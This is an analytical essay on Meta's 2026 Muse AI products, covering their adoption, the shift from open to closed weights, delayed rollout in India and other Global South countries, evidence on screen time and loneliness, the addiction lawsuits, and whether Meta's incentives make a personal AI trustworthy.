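Witman reports that Muse quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. According to a Fortune headline, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had used it, and that demand was so high that Meta had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Ten million is a lot for a new app in one country, though it is only about 0.3% of the three and a half billion people Wang said use a Meta app every day. Neither the download count nor the user count measures how many people came back after the first week, which would be a better sign that they found the agent useful.

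Muse has most of the functions in Wang's examples, from exercise plans to dinner invitations. Meta's demonstrations of Muse Wonder follow the speech even more closely. They include planning a Saturday run, working out wedding seating, choosing personal gifts and dealing with an insurance claim, which roughly match, in order, Wang's examples of a health plan, an event, being a better friend and saving time.

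The executives' favourite uses are less convincing. Zuckerberg uses Muse for coaching on his martial arts technique between rounds, and Wang uses it to find rare loose-leaf teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Both are pleasant to have, but a good search engine can find tea, and Wang, who heads a division worth billions, probably has human assistants for anything urgent.

The evidence lacks a measure of how often Muse finishes a job properly. Scores for the underlying models are only a rough guide, since the agent also depends on its memory, its browser and the websites it uses. A useful trial would give a few hundred people the same tasks, such as arranging a dinner for twelve, with and without Muse. It would compare how long they took, including any checking, and count the wrong bookings. For the health plan, the trial would have to run for months and measure whether people slept and exercised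 more, which ten weeks of download figures can't show.

### From open models to closed ones

Meta had built its reputation among developers on the open-weight Llama models, but Muse Spark was its first leading model with closed weights. Kahn called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because most outsiders could not buy access at first. Zuckerberg promised on the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

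He kept that promise in August with Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes a model of 30 billion parameters that can run an agent continuously on a Mac, or on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. It can fit on such a card if the software stores each parameter in four bits (half a byte), a common way to shrink a model. Glimmer then takes up about 15 gigabytes, and a good gaming card has 24. It has the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as the Omnilingual models, but *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) still puts "open source" in quotation marks. Many programmers reserve that term for projects that also release everything needed to build them, which for an AI model would include the training data.

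The larger release came on 15 October, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offered a model with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the version from August. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters, about 5%, for any one token, so a computer must hold the whole model in memory but read only a small part of it at each step. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 816 gigabytes. Two of Apple's largest Mac Studios have 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them, so Meta can truthfully say that the model runs on a desk, though the hardware is expensive.

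Meta's claim to the best American open model is plausible but modest. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index twelve days later, it named two Chinese models as the best with released weights, at 32 points each, so Muse Spark Open had either scored no higher or not yet been tested. Its licence is narrower than Glimmer's, letting "many developers" use the model without paying but restricting commercial use.

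Meta now keeps its best models closed and releases small or older ones. By the time it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had already replaced that model with 1.3 and launched Muse Wonder. This is a reasonable commercial compromise, and it gives outsiders far more than they had in April. A group like the one behind OncoSeg could adapt Glimmer on a single graphics card and keep its data on its own machines. It could also adapt Muse Spark Open in-house if it had the hardware and could accept the licence. To use Muse Wonder, it would have to send its data to somebody else's servers and pay by the token.

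## Did India and the Global South get AI designed for their needs?

In Delhi, Wang asked for a partnership in which governments "can build for your needs, not ours". He did not explain what building for those needs would involve.

Suppose a farmer in Odisha wants to insure a rice crop through the government's scheme before the deadline. An AI assistant would have to understand spoken Odia, know the scheme's rules, and work on a cheap Android phone with an unreliable connection. It would need to pay the premium through UPI, India's system for instant bank transfers, and the farmer would have to be able to afford the assistant. If thousands of farmers came to depend on it, the state government would also want to be able to correct its mistakes and keep it running if the supplier lost interest. Translating an American assistant's menus into Odia would meet very few of these needs.

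### What reached India, and when

| Product | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark in the Meta AI app | 8 April 2026 | April or May |
| Voice conversation with Muse Spark | 12 May | May, in English, Hindi and Bengali |
| Shopping help | From 8 April | Promised for later in 2026 |
| Muse Spark in Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses | From May | Not included in the May release |
| Muse, the personal agent | 8 September | Waitlist as of 10 November |

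Accounts conflict on when India first got Muse Spark. In April, Meta promised the basic upgrade everywhere its assistant's app and website already worked. But The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark AI Assistant With Multilingual Voice Interaction Features* reports that India received the model a month after "select global markets". Both could be right if text came first and Indian outlets treated the voice launch as the arrival of the whole model. India got the voice features with almost no delay.

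The other features arrived more slowly. According to The Mainstream's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI model in India*, Indians could at first use only voice, and only in the separate Meta AI app. Shopping and Live AI, which answers questions about whatever the phone's camera is pointing at, would follow later in the year. The new model had also yet to reach WhatsApp, where Indians are most likely to use Meta AI. Lakshmi's *Meta AI is rolling out Muse Spark across its apps* lists the shopping tools among the features India was getting. The Mainstream's account is more convincing because The Bridge Chronicle reports the same thing, and both articles separate Meta's global announcement from what Indians could use.

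Wang had called live translation in glasses transformative, "perhaps most especially in countries like India". In May, Meta limited the glasses update to the United States and Canada. In September, it unveiled virtual-reality glasses for $1,299, AI glasses without a camera, and Muse Charm, a pocket device for its agent. *Meta unveils $1,299 VR glasses, camera-free AI glasses and Muse Charm* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Meta had not yet announced an Indian launch.

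The Muse agent had not reached India either. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Meta Muse not available in India* that its icon appeared in Instagram's sharing menu for some people there in October, but those who tapped "Get app" learned that it was "not available in your country". Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) reported that by 10 November, nine weeks after its launch in the United States, Muse had reached Canada, Japan and Singapore, while Indians were on a waitlist. Meta had said only that Muse would come to its Ray-Ban glasses in India "in the coming months". Two weeks later, Manga (2026) reported in *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* that it had launched in Britain, a rich country like the other four.

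The delay does not seem to be technical. Free Press Journal reports that The Hindu found some people who signed up for Muse through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, could keep using it from India after turning the VPN off. (This breaks Meta's terms, and they could lose their accounts.) So the agent can run over Indian connections, and the reasons are more likely legal, commercial or payment-related.

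### How well it fits

Hindi and Bengali were the first languages of about 52% of Indians at the 2011 census, so voice support in those two is a real adaptation, as is letting people switch languages mid-conversation. The farmer in Odisha would still have to use a second language. Meta has the technology to add more languages. In September it released Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech recognition model that supports five major Indian languages and handles speech that mixes languages, according to Telangana Today's *Meta launches ‘Muse Voice Transcribe’ with native support for five Indian languages* (2026). But the model was first used for dictation on Macs and in the programming tool Muse Code. Other developers could pay to build it into their own products.

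Local knowledge is harder to judge. The Indian launch advertised cricket scores and news, which any search engine provides, and Meta's main demonstration of the assistant in April featured a family holiday in Florida. Meta AI could do better when someone looks up a place, because it can show public posts by people who live there. In a town where many people post on Instagram, these may be more useful than a guidebook, but they won't help much with the rules for crop insurance. A good test would ask the assistant, in different languages, several hundred questions about Indian schools, benefits, food and law, and have local experts mark the answers.

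Meta AI and the basic version of Muse are free, which is a big point in Meta's favour, but the paid plans seem much less suited to India. Free Press Journal reports unconfirmed prices of 1,799 rupees a month for Muse Power and 8,999 for Muse Max, about 5% below the converted American prices of $20 and $100. A year of Power would cost about 9% of India's GDP per person, compared with about 0.3% in the United States. Meta charges much less for some other products in India. *Meta One Subscription Bundle For Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp Launched In India* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists WhatsApp Plus at 79 rupees a month, less than a twentieth of the reported price of Power. Running an agent costs far more than adding features to a messaging app, so Meta may not be able to go that low. But if the free version has tight limits, most Indians will have an agent for occasional errands, not one that works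 for them all day.

WhatsApp suits cheap phones because it already runs on them and a text question uses very little data. The AI still needs a connection to Meta's servers, since even Muse Glimmer, at about 15 gigabytes, is far too big for a cheap phone with perhaps 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory. Meta could offer an automated phone line for people with basic handsets, as I-Stem does, but the 2026 releases included nothing like that.

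A data centre in India will reduce delays a little. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 130 milliseconds to a server 13,000 kilometres away and 10 to one 1,000 kilometres away. People might notice the difference in a spoken conversation, where they normally reply within about a fifth of a second, but not in a written answer that takes several seconds to generate. The farmer's problem is more likely to be the connection over the last few kilometres between the phone and the mast.

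Payments are the clearest gap for an agent. WhatsApp has offered UPI transfers since 2020, but regulators capped its number of payment users until the end of 2024, and PhonePe and Google Pay handle most of the traffic. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026), Meta agreed in June 2026 to invest $900 million in Cred, an Indian payments company, and chose Cred's founder, Kunal Shah, to run WhatsApp worldwide. Outlook Business puts Meta's stake at 20% and describes the deal as part of a larger plan for payments and commerce in India. Shah's appointment could do more for local design than any feature released that year, because it gives someone who has built products for Indians authority over the app that matters most in India. OpenAI had made a deal earlier, in October 2025, when it joined the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, and the payments firm Razorpay in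 a pilot that let people shop and pay inside ChatGPT.

Indian developers can download and change Meta's smaller or older models, but Meta alone decides how the assistant in WhatsApp behaves and when it changes.

### What heavy use shows

In the summer of 2024, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that India had become the largest market for Meta AI. Rediff's *India Leads in Meta AI Usage* (2024) adds that Li saw especially promising signs on WhatsApp in how many people returned to the assistant and how much they used it. Such usage is often a company's best response to criticism that its product doesn't suit a country.

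The timing makes India's first place weaker evidence than it seems. Meta had opened the assistant to Indians generally only that June, and in English, according to afaqs!'s *Meta AI rolls out for Indian users*. It added Hindi in late July, about a week before Li spoke. India therefore took first place almost entirely with an assistant that worked in English, and the obvious explanation is that Meta put a new button in an app that hundreds of millions of Indians already opened every day. Ranking by country also favors the country with the most WhatsApp users. Better evidence would be the share of Indian users who ask Meta AI something every week, broken down by language, before and after Muse Spark arrived.

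In February, Wang said small Indian firms were already using business agents. But India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) dates the Indian launch of Meta Business Agent to July, more than four months after the speech. Wang may have meant an earlier tool or a trial. The July release also let people search for businesses inside WhatsApp, which suits a country where many shops have a WhatsApp number but no website.

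### Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia

Kenya's experience in April was much like India's. Dawan Africa (2026) reported that the new Muse Spark features would go to the United States first and other countries later. None of the features it listed were specific to Swahili or M-Pesa, the mobile money service that most Kenyan adults use.

Brazil and Indonesia had waited longer than India for Meta's original assistant. Engadget's *Meta AI will launch in six more countries today, including the UK* reported that it reached Brazil in October 2024 and was due in Indonesia, Egypt and Morocco in the following weeks, with support for Arabic and Indonesian coming "soon". According to TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything…except operating in the EU*, the expansion brought the total to 43 countries and a dozen languages. That is wide coverage, and the added languages made sense given where Meta's users live.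 But two years later, none of the three countries was among those where Free Press Journal found the Muse agent.

Meta's assistant was delayed in Brazil because the country's data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI, and Meta responded by suspending its generative AI tools there. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify people and give them a simpler way to object, and the assistant launched about six weeks later. Brazilians got the product a few months late and with more control over their data. Someone who shares Wang's dislike of inconsistent rules would point to the delay, but this is also one of the few cases in which a country outside the rich world got Meta to change its terms, which Brazil did through regulation.

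### What Meta gains in India

India's half a billion users make up about one in seven of Meta's daily users, but they bring in far less money than Americans do. In the last quarter of 2023, when Meta last published regional figures, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 in the Asia-Pacific region. This gap probably explains much of the order in which products arrive. It also explains Meta's interest in business messaging and payments, which can earn money from people whose attention is worth little to advertisers.

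Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that owns India's largest mobile network, Jio, is Meta's main partner. Meta invested $5.7 billion in Jio Platforms in 2020. In August 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture to sell AI to Indian businesses, with an initial investment of 8.55 billion rupees ($96.8 million), according to TelecomTV's *Reliance and Meta target India’s enterprise AI sector*. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, promised "sovereign enterprise AI solutions", as quoted in Inc42's *RIL, Meta Form AI Joint Venture To Deliver Open Source Models*.

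The venture is Indian in that Reliance owns 70% of it and supplies the computing power, but at the launch the partners planned to build on Meta's Llama, whose weights they could keep. Reliance Industries' *Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Limited Appoints Parminder Singh as Chief Executive Officer* (2026), published two weeks after Muse Spark came out with closed weights, refers only to "Meta's AI capabilities". The venture can go on using Llama, but it had no say in Meta's decision to stop making its best models open. An Indian bank that buys "sovereign" AI should ask which model it is getting and whether it could still run that model after the contract ends.

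In June 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would lease its first AI data centre in India, at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Reliance will build it with 168 megawatts of capacity and an option to expand. Meta says the centre will bring the infrastructure for personal superintelligence closer to Indians, though Zuckerberg also said it would help the company "scale our AI infrastructure globally". Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) gives a two-year delivery time, so the full capacity may not exist until mid-2028. Meta's Waterworth cable, which will connect India with the United States, Brazil and South Africa, is due in 2030, according to Wire & Cable India's *Meta Selects Mumbai & Visakhapatnam As Landing Sites* (2025). These long-term commitments make it unlikely that Meta will neglect India for long.

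### What Wang asked of governments

In India, Meta and the state each supply some of Wang's four building blocks (talent, energy, data and compute). The important question is who controls the result.

India has plenty of software talent, but the best researchers can often earn much more abroad or at an American company's Indian office. Meta has contracted 925 megawatts of new wind and solar power in India, in addition to the renewable supply that Reliance will provide at Jamnagar. If those plants average a quarter of their maximum output, they will produce about 230 megawatts, more than the first phase of the data centre can use. Meta also says it will pay the full cost of the centre's energy and water, which addresses a common complaint that residents subsidise such projects.

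India has AIKosh for data, and Meta contributes to it. In December 2025, a government committee proposed giving AI developers an automatic right to train on copyrighted works in return for royalties. This would give Meta the access Wang asked for, but Meta would have to pay royalties set in India.

The imbalance is greatest in compute. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has gathered about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and rents them to researchers and startups for around 65 rupees an hour. If each processor needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, Meta's first phase at Jamnagar, a leased building, could hold 84,000, more than twice as many as the national pool. The building would count towards India's national compute capacity, but Indian startups would have no right to use it.

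Wang's request on regulation was easier for India to meet because it had already accepted most of his position. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics ministry published in November 2025, list "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. They advise against a separate AI law for now, rely on existing laws such as the data protection act, and propose a central group to coordinate ministries and regulators. India does regulate particular harms, and rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February, the day after the keynote.

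In the American debate, technology companies complain of "patchworks" when each state passes its own AI law. The complaint is reasonable within one country, since a startup in Pune shouldn't need different lawyers for Kerala and Punjab. But it conflicts with Wang's wish for AI that serves different countries' needs if it is applied across borders. If India, Kenya and Brazil have different needs, they will sometimes want different rules on children, elections, health advice or personal data, and a company that wants to serve each of them well has to follow those rules. Wang didn't say whether he meant patchworks within countries or between them.

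### A global platform or national models

India is also paying for alternatives. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it access to thousands of subsidised processors. Sarvam presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the Delhi summit. BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a smaller model.

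The strongest argument for relying on a global platform is the cost of staying near the frontier. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, while Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than a hundred times as much. Meta can spread that cost over billions of users, so an improvement made for Americans can reach a student in Patna at little extra expense. If India relied only on its own models, that student would probably wait longer for an AI tutor and get a weaker one.

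The best argument for national models is that they can put Indian needs first. Meta had good commercial reasons to launch its agent in five rich countries before India, and it will have equally good reasons to add Odia after Japanese and to leave Nyishi until last, even if everyone at the company cares about India. A public programme can pay for a language or a service that will never make a profit, and Indian voters and courts can hold it to account. Sarvam's lead over Meta in Indian speech recognition shows that such a programme can succeed without matching Meta's budget.

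National control has its own problems. India still gets most of its processors from American designers, so its models are not fully independent either. A personal AI also has information about its user's health, friends and plans, which many Indians might be even less willing to share with a system close to the government than with an advertising company.

The case for national models is much stronger for speech recognition and public services than for the hardest reasoning, and a single assistant can combine national and foreign models. An Indian model could turn the farmer's spoken Odia into text, a foreign one could work out the answer, and an Indian service could check that answer against the insurance rules and read it aloud. The government could then replace the foreign model if its price rose or its owner withdrew it. Reaching the farmer would be harder, because the natural place for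 such an assistant is WhatsApp, and in January 2026 Meta moved to exclude rival chatbots from it.

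## Would a personal AI reduce passive screen time?

Wang responded to the worry that Meta wants people hooked and "passively staring at screens" by saying that "the whole point of personal superintelligence is the opposite". His examples suggest he expects a personal AI to do people's chores, and people to spend the time saved on their goals and relationships.

A personal AI may not free up much time if it can't do the chores that take longest, or if people spend the time it saves instructing and checking it. They may also spend a free hour on their phones, where Meta's other apps are easy to open. Watching one Reel after another is passive, while typing instructions to an agent is not, so a person's total screen time could fall while the passive part of it grew.

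### Why people suspect Meta

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, and about 98% of it came from advertising. Roughly speaking,

advertising revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

Meta can raise any of these. In 2025 it showed 12% more ads and charged an average of 9% more for each, which together increased advertising revenue by about 22%. The extra ads may not all have come from extra hours, since Meta can also show more ads per hour. But if everybody spent 10% less time in the apps and nothing else changed, advertising revenue would fall by 10%.

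When Wang promised that personal AI would get people away from their screens, Meta was already using a different kind of AI to keep them there longer. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10% in a single quarter.

### The trials over addictive design

A jury was hearing these complaints when Wang answered them. Zuckerberg arrived at the Los Angeles court on 18 February, according to a photo caption in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Digital Watch lists Wang's speech for 2 p.m. the next day in Delhi, or 12:30 a.m. in Los Angeles, hours after Zuckerberg's arrival.

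The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that social media had worsened her mental health. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design, arguing that endless feeds, videos that play automatically and constant notifications had hooked her. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. She had to prove only that social media was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that it was the cause (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

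On 25 March, ten of the twelve jurors found against Meta and YouTube. They awarded Kaley $3 million in damages, recommended another $3 million as punishment, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. Meta's share, $4.2 million, equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July. The company says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

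A day before that verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He did not restrict endless scrolling, autoplay or recommendations because, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, competitors use the same features and restricting Meta alone would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

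The largest case began in a federal court in California on 18 August and was settled eight days later. The states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to six, both of which only a parent can lift. These users can also choose a feed without personalised recommendations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes compulsory "Productive Pauses" after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. A federal judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

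The states put the payment at up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Some reports give $18 billion, probably because Meta counts $12.7 billion plus $5.3 billion that it will pay only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and match the sum, according to Scientific American. Either way, the annual cost is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Florida, which stayed out of the deal, called it "peanuts". The changes to the apps could matter more than the money, although they are easy to overestimate. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that the feed without recommendations will arrive in December, but teenagers who choose it will still be able to open the algorithmic one.

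The new limits apply only in the United States for now, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta’s Teen Safeguards on Facebook, Instagram Apply Only to US* (2026), so Wang's Indian listeners have not benefited from them.

The cases are about children and feeds, while Wang was talking mostly about an assistant for adults, so a verdict against endless scrolling is not evidence that people will become hooked on an agent that books restaurants. But both juries heard detailed evidence about how Meta designs its products and found against the company. That makes it harder to accept an assurance about screen time that came without figures or limits. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the settlement leaves the suits by individuals and school districts in place, so more evidence will probably come out in court.

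### How much time can an agent free?

Wang's agent would mainly handle household admin, such as messages, bookings and reminders. Most housework is physical. In India's 2024 Time Use Survey, women who did unpaid housework spent an average of 289 minutes a day on it, and men who did any spent 88. An agent on a phone can order groceries, but it can't cook them, wash clothes or fetch water. People with full calendars and a lot of paperwork would gain the most, and they are probably better off than most Indians.

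Research on time saved by AI comes mostly from workplaces. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots ought to be useful. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. More than 80% of them spent the saved time on other work, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This is imperfect evidence about Wang's claim, because employers influence how workers use the time they save, and agents can now do much more than the chatbots in the study could. But people also have a backlog of tasks at home, and someone who no longer has to plan dinner may well work on their tax return instead.

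### What do people do with a free hour?

If people do get more leisure, their present habits are a reasonable first guess at how they will use it. According to the American Time Use Survey for 2024, Americans had about 5.1 hours of leisure a day, including 2.6 hours of watching television and about 35 minutes of socialising. If they divided an extra hour in the same proportions, they would watch television for 31 more minutes and socialise for seven. They might use the extra hour differently, though, since someone who already watches plenty of television could decide to go fishing instead.

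Experiments give better evidence than averages. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which freed an average of about an hour a day. Participants spent less time online overall, and more time both watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They were also slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile.

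A much larger experiment found smaller benefits. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues studied about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some participants stopped using the platform for six weeks and the others for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024), Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. So even if Wang's AI did reduce social media use, most adults would probably not feel very different.

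In the experiment most favourable to Wang, reported in *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls and texts. Average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Participants' mental health improved, and they spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing people in person, which is close to the life Wang described. But they had volunteered, and many still could not keep the block on for the full two weeks.

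All of these experiments took the feed away, whereas Wang offers people more time and leaves Facebook, Instagram and the rest on their phones. The results show that many people have better things to do once a feed is gone, but not that they will do those things with the feed still there. In its statement on the August settlement, Meta (2026) argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". If so, people could easily spend the time an agent saves them in WhatsApp watching YouTube.

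### Chatbots and loneliness

Wang also said that a personal AI would deepen relationships. It could remind a user to call a friend, but it could also replace the friend. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen, and suggested that AI could meet some of that demand.

Talking to an AI can ease loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that a conversation with a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching videos did. A chatbot may therefore be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening on Reels.

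In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or one of two kinds of voice, and for personal, practical or open conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with others. But participants chose how long to talk, so the experiment can't show whether heavy use caused these problems or lonely people simply used the chatbot more.

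Gallup's survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries has the same weakness. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who turn to AI for company must also have human friends.

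None of this research tested an agent that runs errands. Asking a chatbot for a list of caterers is very different from telling it about a break-up, and seems unlikely to make people lonely. But Meta wants one personal AI to handle both, with a memory of its user's life and a voice that is always available. The findings on heavy use will apply to it more if it is more pleasant to talk to.

### What Meta built

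In September 2025, five months before the speech, Meta added a feed of short AI-generated videos, called Vibes, to its Meta AI app. Users can also make their own videos or alter other people's. This is an active and creative use of the technology, and Zuckerberg's letter had listed creating things among the purposes of personal superintelligence. But a feed works only if far more people watch than create, so Vibes fits very poorly with Wang's reply. By early February 2026, Meta was testing a separate app for it.

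Meta's April announcement of Muse Spark included a plan to put Reels and posts in the assistant's answers. For someone who wants to know how to fold a sari or whether a restaurant has room for a wheelchair, a 20-second clip may be better than three paragraphs. The assistant could show only that clip. But if tapping it opens the usual feed, the next video starts by itself, and a question about a restaurant can turn into half an hour of Reels.

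The Muse agent is the best evidence on Wang's side, because it keeps working after the user closes the app. A feed earns nothing once the user puts the phone away, but an agent can be most useful then. But Muse also makes unprompted suggestions. A suggestion to leave early because of traffic would save the user time, while a suggestion to look at friends' posts would be the kind of notification that Kaley's lawyers complained about.

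### A party planned inside WhatsApp

These effects can work against each other. For example, suppose a man in Jaipur is planning a housewarming for 30 people, and Meta offers him a capable agent inside WhatsApp. The figures below are invented but meant to be realistic.

| Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding caterers and getting quotes | 60 | 10 |
| Comparing the quotes | 30 | 10 |
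| Writing and sending invitations | 25 | 5 |
| Chasing and counting replies | 40 | 5 |
| Checking the agent's work | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 155 | 45 |

The agent saves him 110 minutes. Suppose that planning by hand makes him open WhatsApp 40 times, and that one time in ten he drifts into ten minutes of videos or other people's status updates. That adds 40 minutes of passive screen time. With the agent he opens the app only 12 times, so the same habit adds 12 minutes. If he then spends half of the 110 minutes he saved watching things, that adds another 55.

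If the agent illustrated its answers with Reels of decorations and food, and he ended up watching videos on half of his 12 visits to the app instead of one in ten, he would watch for 60 minutes in total.

| Minutes | By hand | Agent | Agent with Reels in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on the phone | 155 | 45 | 45 |
| Watching after opening the app | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| Watching in the time saved | 0 | 55 | 55 |
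| Passive screen time | 40 | 67 | 115 |
| Total screen time | 195 | 112 | 160 |

Both versions of the agent reduce the user's total screen time but increase his passive screen time, which Wang said would fall. With the plain agent, the user can prevent that increase by spending less than about a quarter of the saved time on passive viewing. With Reels in the answers, his passive time rises even if he spends all of the saved time with his family. Meta decides what the agent puts in its answers, though it can't control how he uses the time he saves.

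The table also leaves out how chasing replies can help maintain the relationships Wang mentioned. Though tedious, it is also how the host hears that a cousin has changed jobs or an uncle has been ill. An agent that counts the replies saves him 35 minutes, but he would have spent some of that time talking with people he likes. Ideally, the agent would follow up with the caterers and let the host contact his relatives himself.

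### What Meta could publish

Meta could settle most of this with data it already collects or could easily collect. The Indian waitlist for Muse would be convenient for a randomised trial, because Meta could admit a random half of the people on it first and compare the two halves for six months. Comparing people who use Muse with people who don't would not be enough without randomisation, because busy and organised people may be more likely to sign up.

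The trial would not have to be large. To have a good (80%) chance of detecting a true difference of δ minutes a day, each group needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of daily use. If σ is 40 minutes and Meta wants to detect a change of three minutes, it needs about 2,800 people in each group. Millions have already used Muse.

For each group, Meta should publish the daily minutes spent on Reels, Vibes and other feeds, separately from time spent on messages and on instructing the agent. It should also publish how often the agent's notifications brought people back to an app, and how long they watched after a Reel appeared in an answer. With participants' consent, the trial should measure use of the whole phone, since people who use Instagram less may spend that time on TikTok instead. Participants could also report in a short survey how often they had exercised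 or seen friends.

Meta has taken part in research like this before. The 2020 deactivation experiments depended on its cooperation. The August settlement also creates an independent research foundation, and CyberInsider reports that Meta will give it data from consenting users. The foundation will study teenagers' well-being, but Muse launched for adults, so Meta would have to extend the arrangement or set up another.

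Wang's claim would be supported if people with the agent spent clearly less time on feeds, didn't shift that time to other apps, and kept this up after the novelty wore off.

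## Do Meta's incentives make a personal AI trustworthy?

Wang asked his listeners in Delhi to judge Meta by its incentives, arguing that customers would leave a company that misused such an intimate product. That incentive is much weaker when customers can't see the misuse. Restaurants on a busy street serve decent food to keep their customers, but cities still employ inspectors because diners can't see the kitchens.

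Wang conflated whether a personal AI is useful with whether its maker can be trusted. In Digital Watch's transcript, he says that the AI has to help people in their lives, and "if it doesn't, people simply won't use it". He was right, because people notice when an agent books the wrong flight. But they won't notice anything wrong if it books the right flight and its maker uses details of the trip to choose advertisements.

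### What the argument assumes

Wang's argument works only if users can find out when Meta misuses what it knows about them. They must also be able to leave, and their leaving must cost Meta more than it earned from the misuse. The harm must also fall on users, because people without accounts can't respond to it by leaving.

Let g be what Meta earns per user from some misuse, v what a user is worth to Meta, d the share of users who notice, and q the share of those who then leave. Ignoring fines, misuse pays whenever

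g > d × q × v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta earns 1 per user from misuse and each user is worth 10 to it. If 20% of users notice the misuse and 10% of those leave, Meta loses 2% of its users. The expected loss is 0.2 per user, which is less than the 1 gained, so misuse is profitable. The table shows the results when one or two of these numbers change.

| Change to the example | Gain per user | Expected loss per user | Does misuse pay? |
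|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Everyone notices | 1 | 1.0 | Breaks even |
| Half of those who notice leave | 1 | 1.0 | Breaks even |
| Half notice and half of them leave | 1 | 2.5 | No |
| A user is worth 60 | 1 | 1.2 | No |
| A 10% chance of a fine of 10 per user | 1 | 1.2 | No |
| Misuse earns only 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

The loss is calculated by multiplying factors together, so one small factor is enough to make it small. If every user noticed but nine in ten stayed, Meta would break even.

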